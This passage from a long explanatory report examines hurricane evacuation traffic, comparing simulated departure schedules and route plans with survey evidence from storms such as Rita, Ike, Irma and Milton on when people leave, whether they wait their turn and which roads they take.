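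People have reasons not to leave too early, since they need time to pack and may not need to go at all. But a household that cares only about reaching safety soon would reject this schedule, and it would lose nothing on average if everybody else rejected it too. The result resembles the case of a single exit with a steady outflow, where holding cars back makes people wait at home instead of on the road and gets nobody out sooner.

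No schedule in the table could have kept the roads clear, because everyone has to leave within 30 hours and the roads take at least 85 hours to empty. Even under the best schedule, the average trip takes almost 22 times as long as it would on empty roads.

Road capacity affects clearance time more than any of these schedules does. If all the simulated cars are self-driving and follow each other more closely, each lane can carry about two-thirds more cars, and the clearance time falls from 89 hours to 68. Even the capacity assumed for ordinary cars is optimistic. At one car every 1.23 seconds, each lane carries more than 2,900 cars an hour, about twice the flow that Wolshon suggested for freeways in an evacuation.

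Phased departure had larger benefits in other simulations. According to Lee and Kockelman, Madireddy and colleagues found that delaying people in low-risk areas can improve an evacuation dramatically. But Chien and Korikanthimath found that too many stages can slow the outflow and lengthen the whole evacuation.

### When the planned roads slow down

Harris County is in the same region, but later departures shortened the evacuation there. Islam and colleagues ran their best MIP-LNS plan in a traffic simulator in which cars slow down as a road fills. The clearance time rose from the planned 5.77 hours to 24.29. The mean evacuation time rose from 2.12 hours to 9.45, of which 8.01 were spent on the road.

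Much of this increase comes from the planned road capacities, which, as noted earlier, are far higher than real lanes can carry.

Their second method, MIP-LNS-SIM, corrects the plan by trying it out.

1. Assume that cars travel at the speed limit, and use MIP-LNS to find a plan.
2. Simulate the first 10 percent of departures from each starting point.
3. Replace the travel time on each road the plan uses with the average from the simulation, and recalculate the road's capacity from the new speed.
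4. Find a new plan with these figures, and repeat the process ten times.

Simulating everyone in every round would take too long, so Islam and colleagues simulated only the first departures, expecting congestion among these to be fairly typical of the whole evacuation. This worked reasonably well with 10 percent of departures, which gave a planned clearance time within 6 percent of the time in a full simulation. With 5 percent, the error was 17 percent.

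| | Plan that ignores congestion | Plan that allows for congestion |
|---|---|---|
| Planned clearance time (hours) | 5.77 | 18.97 |
| Simulated clearance time (hours) | 24.29 | 20.15 |
| Simulated mean evacuation time (hours) | 9.45 | 8.47 |
| Mean time in traffic (hours) | 8.01 | 1.85 |
| Mean wait at home (hours) | 1.44 | 6.62 |

The second plan keeps people at home about five hours longer on average, yet they reach safety an hour sooner, and the last car arrives four hours sooner. That can happen only if crowded roads let fewer cars through. The flow on a road is its density (cars per kilometre) times the cars' speed, so it falls when extra cars reduce speed by a larger proportion than they increase density. Holding cars back then raises the outflow, which would be impossible at an exit with a fixed capacity.

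The two studies also differ in how much freedom the planner has. Around Houston, every car has to leave no later than a third of the way through the evacuation. In Harris County, the planner can spread departures over most of the evacuation and set separate routes and times for each neighbourhood.

In both Harris County plans, everyone follows the assigned route and timetable exactly, so neither represents selfish evacuees. The 21 percent difference in clearance time is the benefit of planning for roads slowing down, rather than the delay caused by selfish driving.

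The better plan may also be harder to maintain. Under the first plan the roads are jammed, so a household gains little by leaving early. The second plan keeps traffic moving, but the average household waits at home for more than six and a half hours. A household with a late slot could leave at once and probably reach safety hours sooner, but if many did so, they would bring back the congestion that the plan avoids.

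### Why the gaps differ

In the table below, the gap is the extra time under the first option in each comparison, as a percentage of the time under the second.

| Place | Hazard | Choice modelled | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padang | Tsunami | Selfish routes after 200 rounds, against routes with a charge for delay | Mean evacuation time | 7% |
| Padang | Tsunami | The same | Clearance time | 5% |
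| Parts of nine cities | Any | Routes that ignore queues, against optimal routes | Clearance time | at least 13% to 47% |
| Harris County | Hurricane | Shortest route to the nearest exit, against optimised routes, at fixed speeds | Mean evacuation time | 58% |
| Harris County | Hurricane | The same | Clearance time | 134% |
| Houston and Galveston | Hurricane flooding | Everyone leaving early, against a staggered schedule | Mean time in traffic | 20% |
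| Houston and Galveston | Hurricane flooding | The same | Clearance time | −3% |
| Harris County | Hurricane | A plan that ignores congestion, against one that allows for it | Mean evacuation time | 12% |
| Harris County | Hurricane | The same | Clearance time | 21% |

Only the Padang study compares a near-equilibrium with a near-optimum, so only its figures resemble a price of anarchy, at about 1.07 for the mean and 1.05 for clearance. Selfish people who know about the queues already spread out over the streets, because a jammed street is slow for them too. The remaining gap comes from the delay they cause others.

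People who ignore queues also delay themselves. They line up for one exit when another would get them out sooner, and a planner can fix that without asking anyone to make a sacrifice. These poor exit choices account for much of the gap in the nine cities and under nearest-exit routing in Harris County.

The choice of measure can even reverse the result, as it does around Houston, where leaving early means more time in traffic but an earlier arrival. Any gap due to departure times also depends on how the simulator treats a crowded road. Staggering departures can get people out sooner on average only if crowding reduces the outflow. When it does, as in Harris County, staggering can help nearly everyone.

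For a real city, the most important question is how much evacuees know about the queues, since they can't learn about them by rehearsing a hurricane evacuation 200 times. *Modelling Driver Interdependent Behaviour in Agent Based Traffic Simulations for Disaster Management* criticises MATSim and another simulator, PARAMICS, for letting drivers change routes to avoid congestion, which spreads them out. The paper argues that real evacuees instead want to use roads they believe others will be using. If that is right, the 7 percent figure for Padang underestimates the loss from uncoordinated evacuation. But better information alone could then prevent more of the loss, since many drivers would gain by moving to an emptier road.

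## When do people leave before a hurricane, and do they wait their turn?

Simulated evacuees all leave, either at once or when a planner tells them to. Before a real hurricane, many people leave without being told to, many others stay despite an order, and departures stretch over several days. In a Virginia survey, 58 percent of people who planned to evacuate said they would wait for their zone's turn. There is little evidence on whether people do wait when a storm is approaching, and it is less encouraging.

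### Hurricane Rita

Hurricane Rita came ashore near the border between Texas and Louisiana early on Saturday 24 September 2005, less than four weeks after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. On Wednesday 21 September, Rita had grown into a Category 5 storm, the strongest class, and forecasters expected it to strike near Galveston. Officials told people in areas exposed to storm surge to leave. According to The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?*, the governor also urged everyone on the coast between Beaumont and Corpus Christi to go, and Houston's mayor warned residents not to count on being rescued, as people in New Orleans had.

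Estimates of how many people left before Hurricane Rita range from 2.5 million to almost 3.7 million, partly because they cover different areas. The lower figure is for the Houston area, and the higher one, from Baker's *Reflection on Lessons Learned* (2017), is for the whole Texas coast. Even the lower figure was twice what local evacuation plans had expected, according to *An In-Person Survey Investigating Public Perceptions of and Responses to Hurricane Rita* by Zhang, Morss and colleagues.

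By Thursday, traffic had stopped on long stretches of Interstates 10 and 45, and some queues reached 100 miles. Cars that broke down or ran out of fuel blocked lanes. Officials took more than a day to open the inbound lanes to outbound traffic because they first had to barricade more than 100 ramps.

The *Houston Chronicle* and a local television station polled residents of Harris County and seven neighbouring counties soon afterwards. *Most Say They'd Evacuate Again* (Mack, 2005) reports that just over half of the evacuees were off the road within 10 hours, while 21 percent needed at least 20. One respondent, Maria Torres, needed 21 hours for a drive that usually takes three. The regional council's average of 18 to 24 hours is much higher than the poll suggests, perhaps because it leaves out short trips.

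Death counts also differ. The Texas Tribune gives a state total of 139, of which 73 occurred before Rita reached Texas. Twenty-three people died in a bus fire and ten from overheating. Baker attributes more than 100 of at least 119 deaths to the evacuation. In a 2026 retrospective, Public Health Watch counts 107 deaths in the evacuation and six Texans killed by the storm itself. In all three counts, more than half of the deaths occurred during the evacuation or before landfall.

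Few people left mainly because officials told them to. In the poll, one evacuee in five gave an evacuation order as the main reason, while about 70 percent were afraid of the wind and flooding. Zhang and colleagues' students found a similar pattern in a much smaller survey of 120 people on beaches, on piers and in shops along the coast. Of the 109 evacuees who explained their decision, 17 said a mandatory order was the main influence and 31 said it was their own or their family's safety, although about 80 percent of the people interviewed said the authorities had told or encouraged their area to leave. More than half of all respondents said Katrina had affected their choice. The students used a convenience sample, so their percentages are not reliable for the whole coast.

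The poll also gives an estimate of how much of the traffic was shadow evacuation. In areas where officials had called for an evacuation, 62 percent of residents left, compared with 42 percent elsewhere. About half of all residents left, so roughly 40 percent of the population lived in the evacuation areas. For every 100 residents, then, about 50 left, and about 25 of those (0.6 × 42) came from outside the evacuation areas. Rounding in the poll makes this estimate imprecise, but a plan that covered only the evacuation areas would have missed a large share of the cars.

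Households also took more cars than they needed. Almost half of the evacuees travelled in convoys of two or more cars. Among those with three companions or fewer, who could have fitted into one car, 30 percent used several. Political scientist Robert Stein, who ran the poll with Richard Murray, suggested that people were rescuing their cars, their second most valuable possession. That is selfish in the technical sense, because the household saves its car and other drivers bear the delay.

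### Why shadow evacuation fell before Hurricane Ike

Hurricane Ike threatened the same region in September 2008. More than 1.5 million people left, and their trips averaged six to eight hours. Shadow evacuation in the Houston area fell from 40 percent before Rita to 21 percent before Ike. These figures come from a comparison of Harris County residents' experiences in the two storms, which Stein and colleagues at Rice University presented in March 2009 and Baker cites.

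A fall of that size matters for traffic. If 21 percent of the people outside the evacuation areas had left before Rita, instead of 42 percent, about 600,000 fewer people would have evacuated from the Houston area, cutting the total by a quarter.

One possible cause is the phased evacuation by zip code that a state task force introduced after Rita. Russell Henk, the engineer who had suggested it, judged in the Texas Transportation Institute's *Houston Versus the Hurricane* that it worked well. He explained that people had not understood the earlier colour-coded maps but that everyone knows their zip code. Accounts of the earlier arrangements conflict. Public Health Watch reports that local governments had no evacuation zones in 2005, but an evacuee in Mack's article remembered the mayor telling people in particular zip codes to leave before Rita.

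Officials' advice to everyone else changed more clearly. Before Ike, they urged people outside eight low-lying zip codes to stay home, according to Picayune Item's *Texas prepares for an ominous Hurricane Ike*. The county's chief administrator told the vast majority of residents to "stay where you are". The same mayor who had invoked New Orleans in 2005 advised most people to "hunker down in place", according to PBS's *Thousands of Texans Flee Oncoming Hurricane Ike*.

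But the storms also differed. Ike was a Category 2 hurricane when it reached Texas, although its surge was unusually high for that category. Most people Zhang and colleagues interviewed after Rita said they would leave for a Category 3 storm but stay for a Category 2. Going by their answers, shadow evacuation would have fallen sharply before Ike even if nobody had changed the plan. Rita also came soon after Katrina, and Stein doubted that Katrina would have had the same effect if it had struck six months earlier.

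People also remembered the traffic. Eric Pallares spent 25 hours driving from Houston to Dallas before Rita and came home to find only some fallen trees. He stayed for Ike, and a foot of water entered his house. The Texas Tribune reports that tens of thousands of people refused orders to leave before Ike, many of them because of Rita.

A better plan should reduce shadow evacuation but not evacuation from the surge zones, whereas fear of traffic or a weaker storm should reduce both. To tell these explanations apart, we would need the share of people in the same zones who left before each storm. Harris County Flood Control District's *Hurricane Ike 2008* gives only the number who left the zip-code zones, 1.2 to 1.5 million. The refusals are weak evidence because 30 to 40 percent of residents in official evacuation zones usually fail to leave, according to *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, a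 study of Galveston residents' decisions before Ike. The new plan and the clearer advice may well have helped, but the fall from 40 to 21 percent does not measure their effect.

### Orders that people ignore, or never hear about

Wong, Shaheen and Walker (2018), in *Understanding Evacuee Behavior*, surveyed 645 people in Florida about Hurricane Irma. Of those who received a mandatory order, 31 percent stayed. The shadow evacuation rate was 46 percent, but this includes everyone who left without a mandatory order, even people who may have had a voluntary one. A stricter definition would give a lower rate.

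The sample was far from random because local agencies distributed the online survey through social media, websites and alert services. More than half of the responses came from Brevard County on the Atlantic coast. Eighty-two percent of respondents were women, 94 percent were white and 96 percent had a smartphone. People who follow an agency's alerts are probably more likely than others to hear of an evacuation order and obey it, so the true share who stayed may have been higher than 31 percent.

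Of those who received a mandatory order, 87 percent found it extremely clear, so unclear wording does not explain why so many stayed. Of the people who gave reasons for staying, 49 percent said they did not want to sit in traffic, 35 percent wanted to protect their property, 22 percent had to work and 14 percent lacked the money to leave.

Some people don't know that an evacuation order applies to them. Stopa and Schumacher (2025), in *Awareness and Action*, compiled a database of every evacuation order in Florida before Hurricane Ian in 2022 and compared it with a survey that had asked residents whether they thought they were under an order. Of the respondents who were under an order, 44 percent did not know it.

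When so many people are unaware of an order, it distorts the usual statistics. Suppose 440 of the 1,000 people in an ordered zone don't know about the order. Suppose also, for illustration, that those who know leave at the rate seen in Irma, 69 percent, and the others leave at the shadow rate of 46 percent. Then 386 people who know of the order and 202 who don't will leave, or 59 percent of the zone. A survey that counts only orders people remember receiving would put compliance at 69 percent and wrongly classify the 202 as shadow evacuees.

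A community's evacuation behaviour can change sharply within two weeks. Hurricane Helene passed Pinellas County, on Florida's Gulf coast, on 26 September 2024, and twelve people died there. Hurricane Milton struck further south on 9 October. The county ordered everyone in Zone A and in mobile homes to leave for Helene, and added Zones B and C for Milton. Dunn, Ibarcena Woll and colleagues (2026), in *Hurricane Evacuation Decision Making in Pinellas County*, collected 1,324 responses in 2025. The share of respondents who stayed at home fell from 67.5 percent for Helene to 28.8 percent for Milton.

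Most of the people who stayed had received no order. Of those at home during Helene, 25.9 percent lived in a mandatory zone or a mobile home, and the figure for Milton was 26.2 percent. These are shares of the people who stayed, not rates of non-compliance. Dunn and colleagues also report that 42 percent of respondents lived in Zone A and 59.6 percent in Zones A to C, so we can estimate the non-compliance rates, which are in the last two rows of the table. The estimates are rough because they do not separate out mobile homes outside these zones.

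| Storm and area | Stayed although told to leave | Left without being told to |
|---|---|---|
| Rita, Houston area | 38% | 42% |
| Ike, Houston area | no figure | 21% |
| Irma, mainly three Florida counties | 31% | 46% |
| Helene, Pinellas County | roughly 40% | roughly 10–15% |
| Milton, Pinellas County | roughly 13% | roughly 45% |

Both compliance with evacuation orders and shadow evacuation from outside the ordered zones rose between Helene and Milton. Fear can explain the rise in shadow evacuation, but wider orders cannot. Before Helene, 33.7 percent of respondents expected the storm to be very or extremely serious for their community, compared with 78.6 percent before Milton. Of the 219 respondents who had stayed through Helene despite an order, about 85 percent evacuated for Milton.

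The Pinellas sample has weaknesses similar to those of the Irma sample. About three-quarters of the respondents were women, the county's emergency managers helped to distribute the survey, and people answered at least six months after the storms. These weaknesses may explain why 94.8 percent said they knew their evacuation zone, which seems hard to reconcile with the result for Ian. People can also know their zone without knowing that officials have ordered it to evacuate.

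First analyses of a Florida survey suggested that a person's own sense of risk was the strongest predictor of leaving before Irma. Roxane Cohen Silver and colleagues, who described the findings on PreventionWeb, surveyed more than 1,600 Floridians in the 60 hours before landfall and again some weeks later. *Who Evacuates When Hurricanes Approach?* (Stein, Dueñas‐Osorio and Subramanian, 2010) found that the media, neighbours and the perceived risk from wind all influenced evacuation decisions in the Houston area during Rita.

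### Days ahead, and mostly by day

In Wong and colleagues' survey, 42 percent of Irma evacuees left three days or more before landfall, well before a hurricane warning would normally come. At that stage, forecasters still expected Irma to head for the Atlantic coast, where most of these respondents lived.

Such early departures seem to have been common in Florida. Google's estimates of travel times on the state's roads, which draw on data from drivers' phones, suggest that most evacuation traffic left before the start times local officials had recommended. If so, many people had gone before a planner could have assigned them a departure time.

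People left closer to landfall before Katrina and Rita. *Factors Affecting Households' Evacuation Departure Timing*, by Huang, Sun and colleagues, analysed surveys of 1,036 households. The clock times in the table are calculated from its averages and the time of landfall.

| Households | Mean departure (hours before landfall) | Standard deviation (hours) | Clock time of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
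| Coastal Louisiana, Katrina | 36.7 | 12.7 | Saturday, about 10 pm |
| Coastal Texas, Rita | 46.4 | 15.7 | Thursday, about 6 am |
| Inland Texas, Rita | 34.3 | 16.0 | Thursday, about 6 pm |

On average, coastal Texans left 12 hours before people further inland, which is the order a planner would want. But departure times within each group varied so much that the groups overlapped. If departure times in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen inland household would have left before a randomly chosen coastal one about three times in ten. Huang and colleagues conclude that coastal residents had less than 12 hours to leave before inland traffic got in their way. Public Health Watch reports that people from Galveston got stuck behind a growing number of cars from communities north of Houston.

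Average departure times can hide the preference for daylight. The mean for Katrina is about ten on Saturday night, but probably few households left then, and the figure more likely averages daytime departures on Saturday and Sunday. Because people were so reluctant to travel at night, Huang and colleagues compressed the night hours in their statistical models. The models still explained only about a tenth of the variation in departure times, so a planner who knew a household's income, worries and sources of information could not predict well when it would leave.

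In Irma, 33 percent of evacuees left between 6 pm and 6 am, so on average twice as many people left per hour during the day as at night. Wong and colleagues nevertheless describe departures as fairly evenly spread over the day.

This wastes road capacity. Suppose 24,000 cars leave over 24 hours, starting at 6 am, on a road that can carry 1,000 cars an hour. If they leave at an even rate, no queue forms. If two-thirds leave between 6 am and 6 pm, cars join at 1,333 an hour and the queue grows to 4,000 by 6 pm. A driver who joins then waits four hours. The queue shrinks overnight and clears by 6 am. For this reason, Wong and colleagues recommend encouraging people to travel at night, with fuel, food and police available along the way.

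### Waiting for a slot

Most of this evidence concerns whether people leave, but a schedule also depends on whether they wait their turn. Bian and colleagues (2023) asked about this in *Modeling Evacuees' Intended Responses to a Phased Hurricane Evacuation Order*. They sent a survey to 2,500 randomly chosen households in coastal areas near Hampton Roads, Virginia, and received 415 responses. The survey described a Category 4 hurricane and a mandatory evacuation order. Respondents who said they would evacuate were then told that officials wanted zones to leave at different times and that their own zone should wait for a later slot.

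| Most likely response | Share |
|---|---|
| Leave at the time recommended for my zone | 58% |
| Leave without considering the recommended times | 22% |
| Leave with the first group | 8% |
| Leave later than recommended | 1% |
| Don't know | 11% |

Bian and colleagues put compliance at 66 percent by leaving out undecided people and counting those who would leave late as compliant (59/89 = 0.66). If all the undecided people failed to wait, compliance would be 59 percent, and if they all waited, it would be 70 percent.

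Only the 8 percent who would go with the first group clearly intend to leave before their turn. The 22 percent who would ignore the timetable might leave early, late or, by chance, at the right time. The share leaving too early could therefore be from 8 to 30 percent, not counting the undecided.

Fear did not predict who would wait, although it strongly predicts who leaves. Bian and colleagues suggest that fear has already had its effect by the time people decide to evacuate. Practical arrangements mattered more. People who planned to stay with friends or relatives were less willing to wait, possibly because they had further to drive (122 miles on average, compared with 89 for people going to hotels or shelters). People taking more cars were also less willing to wait. Households planned to take 1.34 cars on average, whereas Islam and colleagues gave each household one car in their Virginia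 Beach and Harris County experiments.

The effect of expected delays is harder to interpret. Bian and colleagues' statistical model sorts respondents into two groups, one more favourable to evacuation and to government responsibility for people's safety than the other. In the favourable group, people who expected longer delays were more willing to wait. Bian and colleagues suspect that they trusted the phased order to reduce congestion. In earlier research without a phased order, households that expected longer delays tended to leave sooner, as a selfish driver would to get ahead of the queue. Trust in the plan might therefore lead people who expect delays to wait instead of leaving early, but a single survey is weak evidence for this.

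All these answers describe what people intended to do. The question did not say how long the wait would be. In the congestion-aware plan for Harris County, the average wait at home was 6.6 hours. Respondents also could not see their neighbours packing, and a household that agrees to a later slot in a questionnaire might change its mind once half the street has left.

Real phased orders have produced little evidence on whether people wait their turn. Bian and colleagues describe the strategy as under-studied, although Florida, Louisiana and Texas all include it in their plans. They also cite research in which compliance with ordinary evacuation orders ranged from 12 to 97 percent between hurricanes, so even a reliable figure for one storm would be a poor guide to the next. Ike comes closest to a test, but the available figures show who left, not whether each zone kept to its time. Officials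 in the Houston area told Public Health Watch that they have not needed a mass evacuation since they drew up the current zones. The early departures before Irma are the most relevant evidence from a real storm, and they suggest that an official start time does not hold people back. But people who leave before any instruction reaches them have not necessarily refused to wait, so these departures do not directly test the 58 percent figure.

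### How well the departure games fit

In the queueing game where only the time of escape matters, everyone leaves as soon as the warning comes. This prediction fails over a whole hurricane, because departures are spread over days, but it does better over a single day. About a third of Rita's evacuees left on the Wednesday, when officials first asked people to go. The most alarming forecast of the week came that evening, and more than half of the evacuees left on the Thursday. Because a forecast reaches everyone at the same moment, households that decide separately can still leave at the same time.

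Vickrey's game with a deadline better explains the spread in departure times, because its players weigh time in traffic against the danger of getting out too late. But Rita's evacuees do not seem to have reached an equilibrium, since one of them, Maria Torres, said she would leave earlier next time.

People respond to expected congestion, as all these games assume. However, the games fix the number of cars, while real households can avoid a queue by staying at home. Traffic was the most common reason for staying before Irma, and it led some people who had evacuated for Rita to stay at home for Ike. Queues can therefore keep people who should leave in danger. For the same reason, a plan that keeps traffic moving may attract more cars than its designers expected.

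People seem less tempted to leave before their turn than the theory implies. In the example of two zones sharing one exit, every household with a late slot gains by leaving early, yet most of the Virginia respondents said they would wait. This may be because EGRES and the two-zone example count an hour at home the same as an hour on the road, from the moment the evacuation starts. Two days before landfall, people are safe at home and can use the time to pack, work or see whether the storm turns. Waiting becomes a sacrifice only as the danger approaches. In a hurricane, planners may therefore find it as hard to get the first zones to leave on time as to persuade the later ones to wait.

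## Which roads do hurricane evacuees take, and do they follow recommended routes?

Hurricane evacuees travel mainly on highways, and by 2017 most of those in one Florida survey used GPS navigation. Habit and GPS directions can both lead evacuees to take roads other than the official routes. It is still uncertain whether the resulting traffic is close to an equilibrium. Two projects have fitted route-choice models to traffic counts from real hurricanes, but neither compared travel times on alternative roads at the same hour.

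### Familiar, recommended and switched routes

*How to Evacuate* (Sadri, Ukkusuri and colleagues, 2013) models how households that left before Hurricane Ivan in 2004 chose their routes. A household could take its usual route, follow the one that emergency officials recommended, or change routes on the way to save time. Of these, only changing routes to save time resembles the selfish route choice in the theory.

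They used a mixed logit model. In any logit model, a household's circumstances give each strategy i a score V_i, and the probability that the household chooses it is

e^(V_i) ÷ (sum of e^(V_j) over all the strategies j).

If the three strategies have equal scores, each has a probability of one third. If the recommended route's score then rises by 1, its probability rises to 58 percent. In a mixed logit, the weights used to calculate the scores vary between households, so the same circumstance can make one family more likely to take the recommended route and another less likely.

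Sadri and colleagues found that a household's choice of route depends on a complex interaction of where it lives, how it evacuates and its social and economic position. Equilibrium models usually leave these factors out and assume that households choose routes by travel time alone.

In the Irma survey by Wong and colleagues, 64 percent of evacuees travelled mainly on highways and 14 percent mainly on other major roads. The share who used GPS navigation for routing was also 64 percent, though it may have been lower among Florida evacuees as a whole, since almost everyone in the sample had a smartphone. Worry about traffic and worry about finding petrol both helped predict the type of road people took, so some drivers probably considered more than speed when choosing a route.

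Heavy highway use does not by itself show that people chose highways out of habit. In the earlier example of two roads out of town, all 4,000 selfish drivers took the highway because it was never slower than the back road.

Officials may also have trouble getting their recommendations to drivers. In *Coastal Bend Hurricane Evacuation Study*, Bierling, Lindell and colleagues (2020) surveyed households in eight Texas counties about Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Respondents rated how often they had consulted each information source, from 1 for never to 5 for at least seven times a day. Local news averaged 3.54, friends and other peers 3.03, and local authorities only 1.69, the lowest of any source. People may still have heard official advice through the news. The survey used a random sample of addresses, but only about 16 percent responded, and Hispanic residents were heavily under-represented.

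### What people say they would do in a jam

Surveys of intentions suggest that many drivers would leave a jammed road if told about another route. Robinson and Khattak (2010), in *Route Change Decision Making by Hurricane Evacuees Facing Congestion*, collected 841 valid responses in Hampton Roads, Virginia. They asked people to imagine being two hours into an evacuation when traffic slowed to less than 10 miles an hour, with the next exit in sight.

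About a third (32.5 percent) said they would turn off at once without any information. The table shows how many would do so after a longer delay.

| Information about another route | After 30 minutes | After 1 hour | After 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no figure | just over 45% | no figure |
| Road sign suggests a route | 75% | 80% | 84% |
| Public radio describes a route | no figure | 82% | 89% |
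| Sign also mentions petrol, food and lodging | 79% | 88% | 92% |
| Sign says state police are guiding traffic | 84% | 90% | 94% |

Without information, more than half of drivers would still be on the highway after an hour of crawling. They may stay because they know nothing about the side roads and can't tell whether they are faster, rather than out of blind habit. Suggesting a specific route raised the share who would leave the highway from about 45 to 80 percent. With police, the share was only a few percentage points higher than with a sign mentioning services.

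These answers may not predict what people would do in an evacuation. The sample was not random, and the region had never had a mandatory evacuation. People who detoured around everyday traffic at least once a week were no more likely than others to say they would detour in an evacuation. Age, gender, education and income explained at most about 6 percent of the variation in the answers. *Selection of Source and Use of Traffic Information in Emergency Situations* (Robinson and Khattak, 2011), which uses the same respondents, cites earlier research on commuters that found a significant gap between what drivers said they would do and what they did.

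Even drivers who want to switch routes may not be able to. Robinson and Khattak (2012), in *Evacuee Route Choice Decisions in a Dynamic Hurricane Evacuation Context*, put the stated intentions into a simulation with about 750,000 vehicles. They cut the capacity of one stretch of road to 35 percent for an hour and followed the traffic for a little over three hours. They tested this on Interstate 64, whose alternative is a large road with several access points, and on US-460, whose alternative is a country road.

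| | I-64, no information | I-64, with information | US-460, no information | US-460, with information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on the alternative road | 741 | 4,444 | 529 | 1,255 |
| Vehicles leaving the region on both roads | 12,067 | 12,734 | 9,430 | 9,404 |
| Duration of the queue (minutes) | 166 | 87 | 195 | 190 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the queue on I-64 without information lasts 196 minutes.)

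The difference comes from the roads' capacities. During the closure, I-64 could pass about 1,500 vehicles an hour and its alternative 3,570, so about 70 percent of the traffic could usefully turn off. US-460 could pass about 1,250 and its alternative only 312, so only about 20 percent needed to. When about 80 percent want to turn off US-460, most cannot, and those who try fill the access roads. Only 13 percent of evacuees there got onto the alternative road, and the evacuation went no faster.

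Drivers who all react to the same sign can therefore switch in far larger numbers than they would at an equilibrium.

### Navigation and the driver's own fastest route

A navigation app compares routes for one car at a time and, like a selfish driver, does not count the delay that car would cause others.

Suppose 5,000 cars leave the town in the two-road example instead of 4,000. The highway still takes 20 + x/100 minutes when x cars use it, and the back road always takes 60 minutes.

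| | Cars on highway | Cars on back road | Highway (minutes) | Back road (minutes) | Mean (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the highway from habit | 5,000 | 0 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Equilibrium | 4,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System optimum | 2,000 | 3,000 | 40 | 60 | 52 |

If everyone starts out on the highway, an app will recommend the back road, which is ten minutes faster. Once 1,000 drivers have switched, both roads take 60 minutes and the app has no faster route to recommend. To reach the optimum, another 2,000 drivers would have to stay on the back road while the highway became 20 minutes faster. An app that looks for each driver's fastest route would send them back to the highway.

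In this example, habit delays the average driver by ten minutes and selfishness by another eight. Only one driver in five has to use the app for traffic to reach an equilibrium, which removes the delay from habit. This assumes that the app predicts traffic correctly. Graf and Harks showed that drivers who react only to current queues can do much worse than they would in an equilibrium.

Texans have used traffic information during evacuations much as one would expect selfish drivers to. Jiang (2023), in *Survey Analysis for Evacuee Preferences on Real-Time Traffic Monitoring Systems in Texas*, analysed 1,398 responses to an online survey, about 62 percent of them from people who had evacuated at least once. Of these evacuees, 50.2 percent had used real-time traffic data to help choose a route or destination in their most recent evacuation. They most often used it to choose a route before leaving,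 and next most often to change their route or destination on the way.

Across all the storms, more people used radio (25.7 percent) and television (23.2 percent) than navigation apps (15.1 percent). But many respondents were describing Hurricane Rita, nearly two decades earlier, when few people had live traffic data outside the big cities. Among those who evacuated after 2006, apps were the most common source.

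Only 23 percent of those who used the information reported no problems with it. Roughly equal numbers of the others mentioned lost phone or internet service, wrong travel times and a lack of information about road conditions. Complaints were fewer in the later storms. Drivers who lose their signal on a rural highway have to rely on habit, road signs and the radio.

Better traffic information could also put more cars on the road, since about 40 percent of the people who had not evacuated said they would reconsider if they had it.

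### Reconstructing the traffic of Hurricane Irma

Feng and Lin (2021), in *Reconstructing and analyzing the traffic flow during evacuation in Hurricane Irma (2017)*, used game theory to estimate traffic on all of Florida's highways. Officials had counts only for the main ones, in three-hour periods. Feng and Lin filled in the rest for each period by assuming that drivers were in a Wardrop equilibrium.

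1. Divide the state into 15 zones and guess how many cars travel between two neighbouring zones.
2. Spread those cars over the roads until no driver could gain by switching.
3. Compare the result with the count on the main highway. If the calculated flow is too low, assume more cars, and if it is too high, assume fewer.
4. Combine the results for all pairs of zones. Where cars from different pairs share a road and make it slower than the main highway, remove cars at random until it is no longer slower.
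5. Add long-distance traffic to the direct routes between distant zones until these are no faster than the indirect ones.
6. Add the arrivals to each zone's population, since they may drive on, and go to the next period.

The travel time on a road comes from a standard formula,

t = t₀ × (1 + α(x/c)^β),

where t₀ is the time on an empty road, x is the flow and c is the capacity. For a freeway with a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, α is 0.88 and β is 9.8. A road at 80 percent of capacity is then only 10 percent slower than an empty one, but at 110 percent of capacity it takes more than three times as long.

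In the reconstruction, about four million vehicles evacuated. More than half of the traffic from both Miami and Tampa headed for Orlando, and the two peaks arrived there at almost the same time on 7 September, starting a jam that spread through the state. Drivers could do little to avoid the jam by choosing another road, because Florida is so narrow that most routes north from Miami and Tampa pass through the Orlando region.

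Feng and Lin checked their evacuation rates against a study of location data from 1.3 million smartphones.

| Place | Reconstruction | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|
| Key West | 90.1% | 93% |
| Miami | 38.7% | 45% |
| Tampa | 52.6% | 56% |
| Orlando | 22.1% | 27% |
| Jacksonville | 7% | 5% |

The phone study counted anyone who spent more than 24 hours at least 100 metres from their home area, while the reconstruction covers only trips of more than 50 miles. That may explain why the reconstruction's rates are mostly lower.

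Key West has only one road out, so its figure is no evidence about route choice. In the reconstruction, the total traffic leaving Miami is four to seven times the flow on the main highway. If everyone had taken that highway, the same counts would imply an evacuation rate of only 6 to 10 percent, far below the 45 percent in the phone data. People leaving Miami must therefore have used many roads, though travel times on those roads may have differed.

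Travel times between zones also matched a second phone dataset, with about 300,000 users. About 30 Twitter posts gave a further check. One driver reported 14 hours from Miami to Gainesville, and the reconstruction gives 12 to 14. Another needed five hours for a trip that usually takes two, but the reconstruction's range is four to ten hours, so this match is weak evidence.

None of these checks tests the equilibrium itself, which Feng and Lin assumed from the start. They needed all the highway counts, so they could not hold some back for a test. The phone data show how long trips between zones took, but not whether a driver could have arrived sooner by a different road.

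The travel-time formula is another weakness, because it gives short travel times whenever flow is low, even if the road is jammed. At the station where Ren found jammed traffic flowing at no more than 64 percent of capacity, the formula would predict a delay of about 1 percent.

Feng and Lin also compared their method with two dynamic models, which follow queues as they grow and shrink. They did this only for the Miami region because the dynamic models take so long to run. All three gave similar outflows, although Feng and Lin's were slightly higher, probably because their model is static and spreads congestion over time. Their method took 30 minutes, against 8 hours for a model by Balakrishna and colleagues and 24 hours for one by Ma and colleagues.

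For the comparison, Feng and Lin had drivers in both dynamic models choose routes with some randomness. The similar results give some confidence in the estimated number of cars. They also suggest that we cannot tell from a city's total outflow whether its drivers are in an exact equilibrium or only roughly choosing the faster roads.

### Twenty scenarios for Hurricane Ida

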